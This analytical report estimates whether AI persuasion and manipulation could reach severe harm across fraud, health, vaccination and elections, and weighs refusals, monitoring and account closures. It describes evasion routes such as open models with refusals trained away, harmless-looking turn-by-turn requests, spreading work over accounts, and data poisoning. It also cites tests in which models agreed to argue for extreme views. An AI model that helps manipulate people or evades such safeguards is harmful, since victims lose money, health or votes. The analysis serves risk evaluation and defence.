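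*Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms* tested ordinary chatbot apps. Claude and ChatGPT refused every request for health disinformation, but Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Gemini had substantial weaknesses. In *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards*, two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek wrote nearly everything the testers asked for. GPT-4o, accessed through Copilot, wrote 35 of 50 requested pieces after repeated attempts.

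All of these tests measure whether models refuse, so they bear on residual risk, not on Google's threshold. They don't show whether anyone would have believed the answers. Several of the models are also old, and developers may have since fixed the weaknesses, but a misuser can avoid such fixes by running a model that anyone can download.

Data poisoning, which means planting false text in a model's training data, might let someone reach patients through a chatbot that someone else controls. *Generative AI and health misinformation* cites an experiment that showed that medical models are vulnerable to this. Changing the answers of a major company's model without anyone noticing would presumably be much harder.

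### An estimate for vaccination

Suppose a campaign reaches 10 million people and lowers vaccination among them by one percentage point, and one in every 1,000 people left unvaccinated dies as a result. The number of deaths is

$$10{,}000{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.001 = 100.$$

This is twice the low bar and a twentieth of the high bar of 2,000. But the assumed risk of death is arbitrary, and the real risk varies enormously between diseases. The table keeps the first two assumptions, so 100,000 people go unvaccinated in every row.

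| Disease and conditions | Deaths | When they occur |
|---|---|---|
| Measles, at US infection rates of 2025 | About 1 | Over 15 years |
| Cervical cancer, United States | About 180 | Mostly decades later |
| Measles, if every unvaccinated person catches it | About 200 | During outbreaks |
| COVID-19, US adults from mid-2021 to September 2022 | About 400 | Within 15 months |
| Cervical cancer, worldwide average | About 480 | Mostly decades later |

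Cervical cancer killed 348,874 women worldwide in 2022, according to Hou and colleagues. About 65 million girls reach vaccination age each year, so at current rates roughly 0.54% of them will eventually die of it. Sehgal and colleagues estimate that vaccination prevents about 90% of HPV-related cancers, which gives about 480 preventable deaths per 100,000 girls. The American row uses the same method, with about 4,300 deaths a year and 2.1 million girls. Both rows assume that the girls aren't vaccinated later and that screening doesn't improve.

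For COVID-19, Katherine Jia and colleagues (2023) estimated that vaccination would have prevented at least 232,000 deaths among unvaccinated American adults in those 15 months. An average of some 60 million adults were unvaccinated, so that is about one preventable death per 260 people. If the three million people in the Facebook estimate had faced the same risk, ordinary news links would have caused over 11,000 deaths, well above the high bar. Many of the three million were probably younger than average or got vaccinated later, so the true number should be lower.

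Measles kills one to three of every 1,000 children who catch it in a rich country. The United States had just over 2,000 cases in 2025 and around five million unvaccinated children, so each had roughly a 1-in-2,500 chance of infection that year. At that rate, about 600 of 100,000 unvaccinated children would catch measles over 15 years, and one would die. If the disease became common again and nearly all of them caught it, about 200 would die.

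Whether measles becomes common again depends on how many other people are immune. Without any immunity, one case infects about 15 others. If a share $c$ of a well-mixed population is vaccinated and the vaccine works for 97% of people, each case infects on average

$$R = 15 \times (1 - 0.97c).$$

At 97% coverage, $R$ is 0.89, and an imported case leads to about nine cases in total before transmission stops. At 96%, $R$ is 1.03, and an outbreak can keep growing. A fall of one percentage point can therefore cause almost no harm or a great deal, depending on where coverage starts. Some victims will be babies too young to be vaccinated, whose parents the misuser never contacted.

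Real populations aren't well mixed, which helps a misuser who concentrates on one community. In 2025 an outbreak centred on a poorly vaccinated community in Gaines County, Texas, caused 762 cases in the state and killed two children. Persuading a few thousand families in one county could change $R$ there noticeably, even though persuading 100,000 scattered across the country would hardly change it anywhere.

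A headline could realistically reach the assumed 10 million people, but conversations with a model could not. If the campaign contacted 10 million people and 2% engaged, as in the invented pension fraud, the model would talk with 200,000. Suppose it permanently dissuaded one in 20 of them, which is generous given how quickly the effects in Sehgal's trial faded. Then 10,000 people would go unvaccinated, and every figure in the table would fall by nine tenths. A campaign during a pandemic like the last one would cause about 40 deaths, just under the low bar, but the bar also includes serious injuries, and COVID-19 hospitalised far more people than it killed. A campaign against measles vaccination would fall well short of the bar unless it set off a large outbreak.

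Only the extra deaths due to AI count towards the threshold. Anti-vaccine movements already have many volunteers willing to argue with strangers, so the model's advantage over existing methods may be smaller than for a fraud gang that has to pay its callers.

### Why a weak effect could still do the most harm

Google's model had its weakest measured effect in health, where participants chose between invented supplements. But a changed health decision can be fatal, which is worse than losing a pension. A weak effect doesn't rule out severe harm, because expected harm depends on the effect multiplied by the loss, and the loss varies far more between health decisions than the effect is likely to.

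At the US government's value of $13.2 million per statistical life, skipping a measles vaccine at 2025 infection rates carries an expected harm of about $130. Skipping a COVID-19 vaccine in 2021 carried about $50,000, equal to the pension lost in the hypothetical fraud. Refusing standard treatment for a curable cancer carries about $3 million. If a model were a tenth as effective at manipulating health decisions as financial ones, its manipulation would do as much expected harm as the pension fraud when the health decision carried a 1-in-26 risk of death. The risk from refusing cancer treatment is far above that level, and the risk from skipping childhood vaccines is far below it.

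People presumably become harder to persuade as the stakes rise, so a tenth may be too high. Sehgal and colleagues mention an earlier trial in which a chatbot made people more willing to take a stool test for bowel cancer but not to have a colonoscopy, which is more invasive. Cancer patients also have doctors and relatives who will argue for treatment.

Even so, a seller of false cures would need to persuade very few patients. At roughly one extra death for every four patients, 50 deaths would take about 210 patients who gave up treatment because of the model, or one in 9,500 of the Americans diagnosed with cancer each year. The high bar would take about 8,500 patients, or one in 235. The seller could find them in online support groups, where a model might pose as a recovered patient and befriend dozens of people at once over several weeks, as romance scammers do. The seller would also earn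 money from each patient, unlike most opponents of vaccination.

No experiment has tested whether a model could persuade cancer patients to refuse recommended treatment. But American cancer registries record such refusals, so an unexplained rise would be visible years before most of the resulting deaths.

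## Politics: elections and public opinion

Changing one person's vote usually harms nobody, whereas a patient who refuses chemotherapy may die from that decision alone. Switched votes affect the result only if there are thousands of them and the election is close, so an evaluator has to compare the number of votes a misuser could change with the margin of victory.

### Experiments on policies and candidates

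The largest experiments took place in Britain. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 adults chat with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The model argued for a fixed position, and participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the chat. The researchers compared these participants with people who had no persuasive conversation. Chats lasted nine minutes on average, although participants could leave after two exchanges and still get paid.

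The August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinions by 8.6 points, and the March 2025 version moved them by 11.8 points. The two versions are probably about the same size, so the difference in persuasiveness seems to come from post-training, the extra training a developer gives a model after it has learned from large amounts of text. The researchers estimate that using ten times as much computing power in the initial training would add only 1.6 points. A chat with GPT-4o was also 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written.

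The study also tested whether post-training could make models more persuasive. A second model, trained on 56,283 conversations, predicted which reply would change a person's mind the most. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, from about 6 points to 9, which matched the older GPT-4o. This may be the study's most worrying result for misuse, because a developer can't ban someone who runs the model on their own computer.

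Personalisation helped much less than many people fear. Giving the model information about a participant's views and background added 0.4 points on average, and no personalisation method added more than one point.

Asking the model to use facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. But the models became less accurate when they made more claims. With the facts-and-evidence instruction, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by an estimated 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had disagreed. In those conditions the AI made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and about 30% of them were inaccurate.

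The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told a larger Llama model to invent information, it made more false claims but didn't become more persuasive. True claims can also mislead. David Rand, a senior author of the study, points out in The Good Men Project that an argument built on accurate claims can leave out important facts.

It is debatable how much of this persuasion is manipulation. A voter who changes her mind because of 22 claims, six or seven of them false, has not been given sound reasons, but if all 22 were true and relevant, she would have been rationally persuaded, even by a one-sided case. Counting honest persuasion as harm makes sense for fraud, but in politics it would make every effective campaign harmful. The measured effects are therefore upper limits on the effect of manipulation.

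Hause Lin and colleagues tested persuasion about candidates instead of policies in *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025). More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (Vargiu and Nai, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, 2025). The model for Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the model for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. Rand told Scientific American that this was "not a huge effect" but substantially more than he would expect from video ads.

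The effects were larger outside the US presidential election. Before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, the models moved opposing voters by about 10 points. The largest shift came in a smaller experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Most Americans had known about Trump for years, but few had thought much about psychedelics, so people may be easier to persuade when they know less about the subject. If so, referendums, primaries and elections for judges are easier targets than presidential elections.

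In all three countries, the models that argued for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims, although the researchers had told every model to stick to facts. Rival campaigns that use the same model honestly could therefore mislead voters to different degrees.

Much of the effect fades within weeks. In the British experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, and about a third of the shift in Lin's study remained when researchers contacted participants again, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*. In Hackenburg and colleagues' later comparison with debaters and canvassers, little remained after five to ten months, so conversations started in the last few weeks before a vote would be the most useful to a misuser.

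### Why the effects shrink in real campaigns

A real campaign has to interest people who are busy with other things and aren't being paid to talk. The company Convos texted more than a million voters before Wisconsin's 2026 Supreme Court election and got just over 10,000 conversations with its chatbot, or about 1%, according to KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates*.

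Javaid (2026), in *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, reports similar figures from another company, Vector Political, which had sent 2.5 million texts and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. One of its partners says 5% to 10% of people reply, and 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts. If so, at most 2% of recipients have a conversation as long as those in the experiments. Both companies sell this service, so their figures are unlikely to be too low.

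Reaching people by text may also get harder. Campaigns and Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent* reports that many voters have begun to ignore political messages and that iPhones can now filter them out of the main inbox.

Voters also hear from the other side. In an experiment, the model's argument is usually the last thing a participant hears before answering. In a real election, a voter who hears the same argument may see an opposing advertisement that evening and talk to her husband about it the next day.

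Field experiments confirm that campaigns change few minds. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 of them in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018). Their best estimate of the average effect of campaign contact and advertising on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections was zero. They found effects when campaigns contacted voters long before election day and researchers measured the result immediately, but those effects faded before the vote.

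That average comes from leaflets, phone calls, advertisements and visits by people, so it doesn't prove that AI conversations would have no effect. But it was measured among ordinary voters in real elections, which is a good reason not to apply survey effects directly to votes. Nature Asia (2025) adds that Lin's participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, and that it is unclear whether the results would hold in real political settings. Knowing this may have put some participants on their guard, in which case a covert campaign could have a larger effect.

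### The cost of a persuaded voter

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) includes the difficulty of reaching people in its estimate of persuasion risk. It builds on political scientist John Zaller's division of persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it, of which most experiments measure only acceptance.

Two experiments with 10,417 Americans measured acceptance, using two versions of Claude from 2024 and 2025. The chatbots were about as persuasive as videos made by people, including real campaign advertisements. In the first experiment, both the chatbot and a video raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. The increase was about 13 percentage points immediately and about 5 points after five weeks.

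Researchers measured the cost of reaching people by buying ads on Meta's platforms that invited people to chat, with and without a $1 payment. They also calculated the cost of recruiting people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They then divided the cost of reaching one person by the assumed lasting effect.

| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter | Estimated maximum number persuaded |
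|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube video ads | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 | 21,000 in a month |
| Chatbot, through unpaid Meta ads | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 | Not estimated |
| Chatbot, through Meta ads offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 | 57,000 |
| Chatbot, through Prolific | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 | 5,500 |

The chatbots look cheaper mainly because Chen and colleagues adjusted the two methods' survey results differently to estimate their real-world effects. They asked 12 experts what share of its survey effect a YouTube advertisement would keep in a real campaign. The median answer was 14%, but the researchers used the lowest, 1%. They assumed the chatbot would keep its full survey effect, which they acknowledge may be too generous.

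With the median discount, a YouTube advertisement would have a lasting effect of 0.7 points and cost about $7 per persuaded voter. The same discount would raise the chatbots' cost per persuaded voter from between $48 and $74 to between $340 and $530. The discount for chatbots should probably be smaller, because people who choose to chat are more attentive than people waiting for a video to start. Still, the undiscounted figures are weak evidence that chatbots are cheaper than advertising.

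The limits on reach are more convincing. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States. On Meta, 8,253 people saw the advertisement that offered $1, and 73 of them wrote at least two messages. To persuade 57,000 people this way, the advertisement would have to reach 130 million Americans. The "voters" in these figures are also people who were persuaded to support a policy, which is easier than persuading them to vote for another party.

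Newer models can be more persuasive than campaign advertisements. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people. In its first experiment, conversations with AI raised support for a tuition policy by 20 percentage points, while a short campaign video raised support for the same policy by 13.5. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. Instructing GPT-4.1 to use information made it less persuasive, so an evaluator who tries only one kind of instruction could underestimate how persuasive a model is.

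The cost per persuaded voter falls only in inverse proportion to a chatbot's lasting effect. If that effect rose by half, the cost would fall from $74 to about $49, but the campaign would still have to find people willing to talk.

### A close election

Suppose that 5 million people vote and the leading candidate wins by 0.5%, or 25,000 votes. A voter who switches takes one vote from the leader and gives one to the rival, so the number of switches needed for a tie is

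$$\frac{5{,}000{,}000 \times 0.005}{2} = 12{,}500.$$

If one conversation in 50 produces a switch that lasts until election day, the misuser needs 625,000 conversations. Real elections can be closer than this hypothetical one. About 5 million people voted in Georgia in the 2020 presidential election, and Joe Biden won the state by 11,779 votes.

The rate of one in 50 is a guess. In Lin's study, the largest shift in the American presidential experiment was 3.9 points, a third of which is 1.3. A third of the shift in Canada and Poland is about 3.3 points. If each point on the scale meant one extra vote per 100 people, which nobody has shown, the rate would be between one in 77 and one in 30. The field experiments suggest it could be much lower.

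A serious campaign could afford these conversations. Chen and colleagues paid about 5 cents per conversation to run the model, so 625,000 conversations would cost about $31,000. Finding people through Meta advertisements would raise the total to around $2 million, if enough of them responded. Paying human callers $20 an hour to hold the same number of ten-minute conversations would cost about $2.1 million. A well-funded domestic campaign could already afford that, so AI would help it less than it would help a small group or a foreign government, which would struggle to hire enough fluent callers in secret.

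Reach is a much bigger obstacle, because one voter in eight would have to talk with the model. If the misuser texted all 5 million voters and 1% responded, he would get 50,000 conversations and 1,000 switches, enough to overturn a lead of less than 2,000 votes. At the same rates, the operative in the opening example, who had 40,000 phone numbers, would have 400 conversations and keep eight people at home.

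A misuser also doesn't know the margin in advance. Suppose that the polls show a tie, and that the final margin follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. A campaign that moves the margin by $m$ points then changes the winner with a probability of roughly

$$\frac{m}{3\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.13m.$$

The campaign with 625,000 conversations moves the margin by 0.5 points, which gives it about a 6.6% chance of changing the winner. With 50,000 conversations, the margin moves by 0.04 points and the chance is about 0.5%. These chances apply only to a tied race and would be much smaller in a state where one side leads comfortably.

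The larger campaign would be hard to hide, because hundreds of thousands of people would have the messages on their phones and any of them could send a screenshot to a journalist. But a journalist who sees ten messages can't tell whether a thousand or a million were sent, and may not find out who sent them before the vote. Companies that look for fake accounts mostly study public posts, so they would miss private conversations.

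The model's developer might notice the campaign, but the campaign's requests could look like an ordinary candidate's. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, the models never refused to argue for their assigned position. A misuser whose account is closed can also switch to another model. According to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026), Anthropic has seen some misusers move to open models after its safeguards hindered them.

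### What campaigns and governments have done

American campaigns now openly use AI to talk with voters. Convos, a chatbot provider, worked for about 10 campaigns in 2025 and was aiming for more than 100 in 2026. In Wisconsin, its client was Defend Our Courts, which supported the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor. Wisconsin Public Radio reported that the chatbot introduced itself as a virtual assistant and targeted voters identified as undecided. It held 10,000 conversations, but Taylor won by such a large margin that they almost certainly didn't decide the election.

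A chatbot that honestly identifies itself and answers questions about a candidate's record is not harmful manipulation, but the same tools would work for someone who hid their identity. Javaid reports that California and North Dakota require campaigns to tell people in the first message that they are talking to a virtual assistant. A foreign government would presumably ignore this rule.

There is much less public evidence of covert conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that influence operations use AI to converse with members of the public. Anthropic disclosed in 2025 that a campaign had used Claude to run more than 100 fake political personas. According to Software Plaza's *Claude AI exploited in global influence campaign using 100+ fake political personas*, each persona had a profile that recorded its activity and political views, and the operators aimed to build relationships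 slowly rather than attract a lot of attention. Neither source shows that such conversations changed any votes.

Voters also start political conversations with ordinary chatbots. Before the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven AI tools on questions voters ask. About 14% of answers on how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 6% could have misled a voter, for example by giving a registration deadline that was too late (NPR, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, 2026). Although these were mistakes rather than misuse, they show how a wrong answer could keep someone from voting without any persuasion.

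Most documented misuse is mass posting, in which people see AI-generated material but don't talk with a model. In October 2026, researchers attributed two fake videos about a Democratic Senate candidate to Storm-1516, a Russian operation that often puts AI-generated faces on real actors. Fifteen automated accounts shared the post, and three accounts with large followings then spread one of the videos, which got about 857,000 views within a day. X had suspended two of the accounts by the following evening, according to KPBS's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026).

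Cyabra, a company that monitors social media, studied six midterm races in five states and classified about 19,300 accounts as fake or coordinated. Roughly one post in nine about these races showed signs of coming from such accounts. But UA.News' *2026 U.S. Elections* reports that real users received 99.8% of the views on X and that there is no evidence the fake accounts changed any votes. Some of the accounts were run by people, so the figures do not measure AI use.

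Two groups of accounts that probably came from China targeted narrower debates about AI in the US. OpenAI banned the accounts and describes them in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). The company's earlier report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), says that misusers typically combine AI with older tools such as websites and social media accounts. That makes it hard to work out how much of a campaign's effect comes from the model.

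Domestic campaigns have spent far more. By October 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project had identified 220 AI-generated political advertisements worth over $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 elections, according to The Standard's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of US midterm elections?* (2026). The money mostly bought airtime and views that a campaign would have wanted anyway, so the total is a poor measure of how much AI adds.

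Mass posting and conversation can also overlap. AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny* reports that Google's AI search summaries, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot all repeated a false accusation against a Senate candidate in Texas that had the hallmarks of a Russian campaign. The tools cited fact-checkers when AFP tested them later, but a person with no access to the models' controls had briefly got them to pass on a false claim to people who asked.

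Google's threshold, read strictly, excludes most of this activity. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is therefore a stronger reason to worry about AI propaganda than to conclude that conversational manipulation has changed elections.

### The dispute over harm

Some researchers think fears about AI and elections are exaggerated. Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argue in *Misinformation Reloaded?* (2023) that there is already more misinformation than people want to read, so producing more of it will have little effect. They also doubt that higher-quality or more personalised misinformation would make a large difference. Chen and colleagues concluded in 2025 that chatbots were not a substantially greater mass persuasion threat than existing methods, though they expected this could change.

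Rival campaigns may also cancel out each other's gains, which is another reason for calm. If both sides win 1,000 voters with equally good chatbots, the margin stays the same. This is plausible for two major parties with similar budgets, but less so when only one side has a foreign government's help, or in a local race where one candidate can't afford to respond. Even if the gains cancel out, voters on both sides would still have heard many false claims.

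Vargiu and Nai, like others who worry more, rightly point out that even an average effect near zero can decide an election when the margin is a few thousand votes. But a misuser has to be lucky or well informed to pick such an election, and the calculation above suggests that most would find it difficult to reach enough people.

Owners of popular chatbots don't have this difficulty, because voters come to them. In a survey cited by The Standard, one in five voters planned to use AI to research a race. In the invented election, that would be 1 million people. If each had one conversation with the same company's chatbot, the company would need to change one vote in 80 to erase the 25,000-vote lead. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that even if every campaign had equal access, developers could gain influence by choosing which positions their models will argue for.

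Outsiders can test a public chatbot by asking it thousands of questions, which makes an obvious bias risky for the owner. A bias that appeared only for undecided voters in certain states would be harder to find. Governments could also pressure developers, or build their own models and limit access to other models.

Google's framework deals poorly with the possibility that a developer misuses its own model, because a developer is unlikely to classify itself as a "threat actor". An outside evaluator should therefore consider this risk separately.

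A misuser can also do harm without changing votes, by making people distrust the result. Researchers and lawmakers quoted by KPBS believe that weakening confidence in democracy is one of Russia's aims. In December 2024, Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of a presidential election after intelligence agencies reported a coordinated campaign on TikTok. Nobody had established how many votes the campaign had changed, but millions of people had to vote again. Loss of trust has many other causes, so it would be very hard to estimate how much of the loss a model had caused.

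The sceptics seem to be right about private misusers who try to persuade a whole electorate through conversation. Their main argument is that persuaders struggle to get people's attention, so their case is much weaker for a government or company that controls a chatbot voters already use.

### Counting what has no price

The method governments use to value deaths, which is based on what people would pay to reduce risk, doesn't work for elections because supporters of rival candidates would pay for opposite results. The cost per persuaded voter can't replace it, because that measures the misuser's spending rather than the harm. At $100 each, switching 12,500 votes would cost $1.25 million, which is far too low an estimate of the harm from stealing a governor's election. If AI made persuasion ten times cheaper, the estimate for the same election would fall to a tenth.

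Evaluators can instead report several quantities that people on both sides could accept, as the table does for the two invented campaigns. The last row assumes that the model makes 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate, as in the most persuasive conditions of the British experiments.

| Quantity | 50,000 conversations | 625,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Votes switched | 1,000 | 12,500 |
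| Change in the margin | 0.04 points | 0.5 points |
| Chance of changing the winner of a tied race | 0.5% | 6.6% |
| Inaccurate claims made to voters | 330,000 | 4.1 million |

The chance of changing the winner is the most useful of these for Google's threshold, since a reversed national election counts as severe. To get the additional risk from AI, the evaluator multiplies that chance by the probability that somebody runs such a campaign in a race that close, then subtracts the risk from campaigns without AI. If the larger campaign had a 10% chance of happening in a given year, and human callers would have had no effect, the model would add about 0.7 percentage points to the risk of a reversed result.

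Evaluators should count people who are tricked out of voting separately from people who switch candidates. A woman who misses the election because a model gave her the wrong date has lost the chance to exercise a political right, whichever candidate she supported and whoever won. Evaluators can also recognise this harm without judging whether an argument was fair.

Election officials already have to make similar judgements. In 2018, the Republican candidate led by 905 votes in North Carolina's ninth congressional district. After investigators found that an operative working for his campaign had illegally collected absentee ballots, the state's election board ordered a new election, without first proving that the fraud had changed the winner.

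## Deciding whether the threshold is met

An evaluator can compare harms as different as a stolen pension, a refused cancer treatment and a switched vote by how many decisions a misuser would have to change. The table combines the figures for finance, health and politics with cases in which one event, or a few persuaded people, could cause the harm. The low severity bar is more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion lost, in a year.

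| Case | Closest measured effect of AI | Loss per changed decision | Changed decisions needed for the low bar | People within reach | Speed | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 46% installed an app for an AI, 18% for a person | About $118,500 | 8,400 | Most adults with savings | Weeks to months | Moderate |
| Giving up treatment for curable cancer | None | About one death per four patients | 210 | Few, and hard to find | Months to years | Low |
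| Refusing a vaccine in a pandemic | Small changes in intention that mostly fade | About one death per 260 people | 13,000 | Most adults | Months | Low |
| Switching votes | 2 to 10 points, of which about a third lasts | Nothing, unless the result changes | No bar; 12,500 to tie the invented election | All voters, but about 1% reply | Weeks | Low |
| Misleading payments staff | None | Up to $25 million | 40 | Staff at many thousands of firms | Hours to days | Low |
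| Recruiting an attacker | None | Up to 51 deaths, in the Christchurch case | 1 | Very few susceptible people | Months | Very low |
| Bank panic | None | About $20 billion per failed bank | Enough depositors to start one run | Customers of weak banks | Hours to days | Very low |

Investment fraud ranks first, although several other cases need far fewer changed decisions. Its victims are easy to reach, gangs already use language models daily, and Gressel and colleagues found that an AI could win people's trust within a week. Scam-linked accounts launder about $19 billion a year worldwide, so AI would have to raise losses by a little over 5% to reach the low bar. The rough estimate for finance was a 10% increase, but if half as many gangs used a model to build trust as that estimate assumed, the extra losses would be about $950 million, just below the bar.

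Persuading cancer patients to give up treatment could do more harm than fraud. At $13.2 million per statistical life, a 10% rise in fraud losses is equivalent to about 144 deaths, or about 600 patients with curable cancers who give up treatment. Around 20 million people worldwide learn each year that they have cancer, so a model would need to persuade only about one in 33,000 of them to do the same harm. Nobody has tested whether a model could do this, and fraud ranks first because the evidence for it is better.

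Vaccination would also rank higher in a new pandemic. In ordinary times it belongs near the bottom, because at recent American infection rates about 5 million children would have to miss a measles vaccine for 50 of them to die.

Elections need a separate entry because the harm of a reversed result can't be measured in money. The larger hypothetical campaign added at most about 0.7 percentage points to the yearly risk of a reversed result. However, if the misuser controls a chatbot that voters already consult, politics might be the most dangerous context.

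The ranking also depends on how the evaluator reads "expected harm at severe scale". If the expected harm itself must be severe, bank panics and lone attackers rank lowest because they are so improbable. They could rank above fraud if the threshold only requires that a disaster become appreciably more likely. Most panics would also be excluded if only conversations with the model count. Google DeepMind (2026) describes the threshold as concerning "direct human-AI interactions", which supports that narrower reading.

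If expected harm has to pass the high bar of 2,000 people or $200 billion, manipulation involving fraud, health or payments staff probably won't meet it. Fraud losses would have to rise more than tenfold, or 520,000 people would have to refuse a vaccine in a pandemic. Misleading a head of government might meet it. If a model made a war that killed 10 million people 0.02 percentage points more likely in a year, the expected harm would reach the bar, but nobody can estimate such a small probability with any confidence.

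A model that can reliably build trust over several weeks therefore probably meets the threshold if "severe" harm starts near the low bar, but the evidence doesn't support that conclusion if it starts near the high bar.

### What safeguards take off the estimate

To get from these figures to residual risk, the evaluator multiplies the additional harm by $s$, the share that safeguards fail to stop.

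Each safeguard lowers a different part of the estimate. When a model refuses, a gang has to go back to its human callers, so refusals push the success rate $p_1$ back towards the old rate $p_0$. Monitoring reduces the number of people a campaign reaches, $N$, if the developer uses it to find and close the misuser's account. Identity checks make it harder to open a new account, which reduces the number of campaigns, $C$.

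Suppose refusals stop 80% of a gang's manipulative conversations and account closures stop 75% of the rest. Then

$$s = 0.20 \times 0.25 = 0.05,$$

and the invented pension fraud adds $50 million a year instead of $1 billion. This assumes that the two safeguards fail independently, which is unlikely because both depend on recognising manipulation in the same text. If 15% of gangs have learnt to make their requests look innocent and get past both, $s$ rises to about 0.19 and the additional harm to about $190 million.

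Closing accounts one at a time does little to stop a misuser with money. If the developer closes each account after 500 conversations, a gang needs 40 accounts to talk with 20,000 people. Opening each one with a stolen identity costs $200, so the gang spends $8,000 on accounts and makes an extra $20 million by using the model. An activist who makes no money from persuading people might give up at that price. To stop the gang, the developer would have to trace linked accounts and close them together.

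Closing accounts is even less useful when the target is a single payments clerk, since the conversation may be over before anyone reviews it. If the misuser runs a stolen or publicly downloadable model, the developer can't monitor its use and the misuser can train away its refusals, so $s$ is close to 1.

### Will a model agree to persuade?

FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, measures how often models agree to argue for extreme views. It instructs a model to persuade someone of a statement, supplies that person's opening reply, and checks whether the model tries. The statements range from "cake is better than pie" to recruitment for terrorism.

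*Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) compares newer models with those FAR.AI tested in August 2025. The older models refused nearly every direct request for help with a crime, but many agreed to persuade someone else to commit one. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Opus, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro almost always argued for controversial views and conspiracy theories when asked. On plainly harmful topics, even the most cautious model tried to persuade about a quarter of the time.

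By February 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 almost never argued for plainly harmful statements. They also refused 15% to 20% of requests to promote conspiracy theories or argue for undermining human control, which earlier models had hardly ever refused. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, however, complied with almost every request, including those on mass murder and human trafficking. Gemini 2.5 Pro had complied with 35% of requests on the same topics.

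The wording of the request doesn't explain this result. Without the sentences calling the exercise research and urging the model to try its hardest, Gemini 3 Pro still complied 75% of the time. The amount of reasoning mattered more. Gemini 3 Pro complied about 90% of the time on the low reasoning setting and 25% on the high one, while GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 stayed near zero on both. Compliance also rose and fell from one Gemini release to the next, so a safety argument written for one version may not hold for its successor. Developers have since replaced all three models.

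Like the health disinformation tests, FAR.AI's test is evidence about residual risk, not about whether the threshold is met. The outside testers in Google DeepMind's report rarely got overtly harmful replies from Gemini 3 Pro, perhaps because they asked differently from FAR.AI, which had the model persuade a third person instead of helping the user directly.

### Manipulation that looks harmless turn by turn

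Even the near-zero rates for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 probably overstate how well refusals would work against real misuse. FAR.AI states the harmful claim outright, while a romance scammer can ask for a kind reply to a widower who misses his wife. Nothing in that request is objectionable, and a novelist or a shy person on a dating site might make it too. The scammer can then write the message about the fake investment himself.

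Harmful manipulation is harder to recognise than dangerous chemistry. A single reply with working instructions for a nerve agent is harmful whatever came before it, but the harm in manipulation often depends on a purpose that doesn't appear in the conversation. This helps explain why commercial filters missed the romance-baiting chats.

Stricter filters would flag many innocent people. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is part of a scam, and a filter catches 90% of scam conversations but wrongly flags 1% of innocent ones. Out of a million conversations, it would flag 90 scams and about 10,000 innocent conversations, so more than 99% of its flags would be false.

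Developers can judge better by looking at whole accounts, because few innocent users befriend 500 strangers in a week using the same life story. This requires them to keep and analyse private conversations, which reduces users' privacy. A gang can also spread its work over many accounts and several companies, so no developer sees the full pattern.

### Google's decision rule

Google DeepMind assesses a new frontier model before its first release outside the company, though it may make exceptions for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. If the results reach an alert threshold, the company examines how close the model is to the Critical Capability Level and draws up a response plan. A model can reach the alert threshold without reaching the level, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did for cyber attacks, according to the model card quoted by ConductAtlas.

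The response plan may also include changing the alert threshold, if the company judges the risk acceptable and the model still far from the level. That is reasonable when a test gives false alarms. For manipulation, however, the threshold is unpublished, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it had changed.

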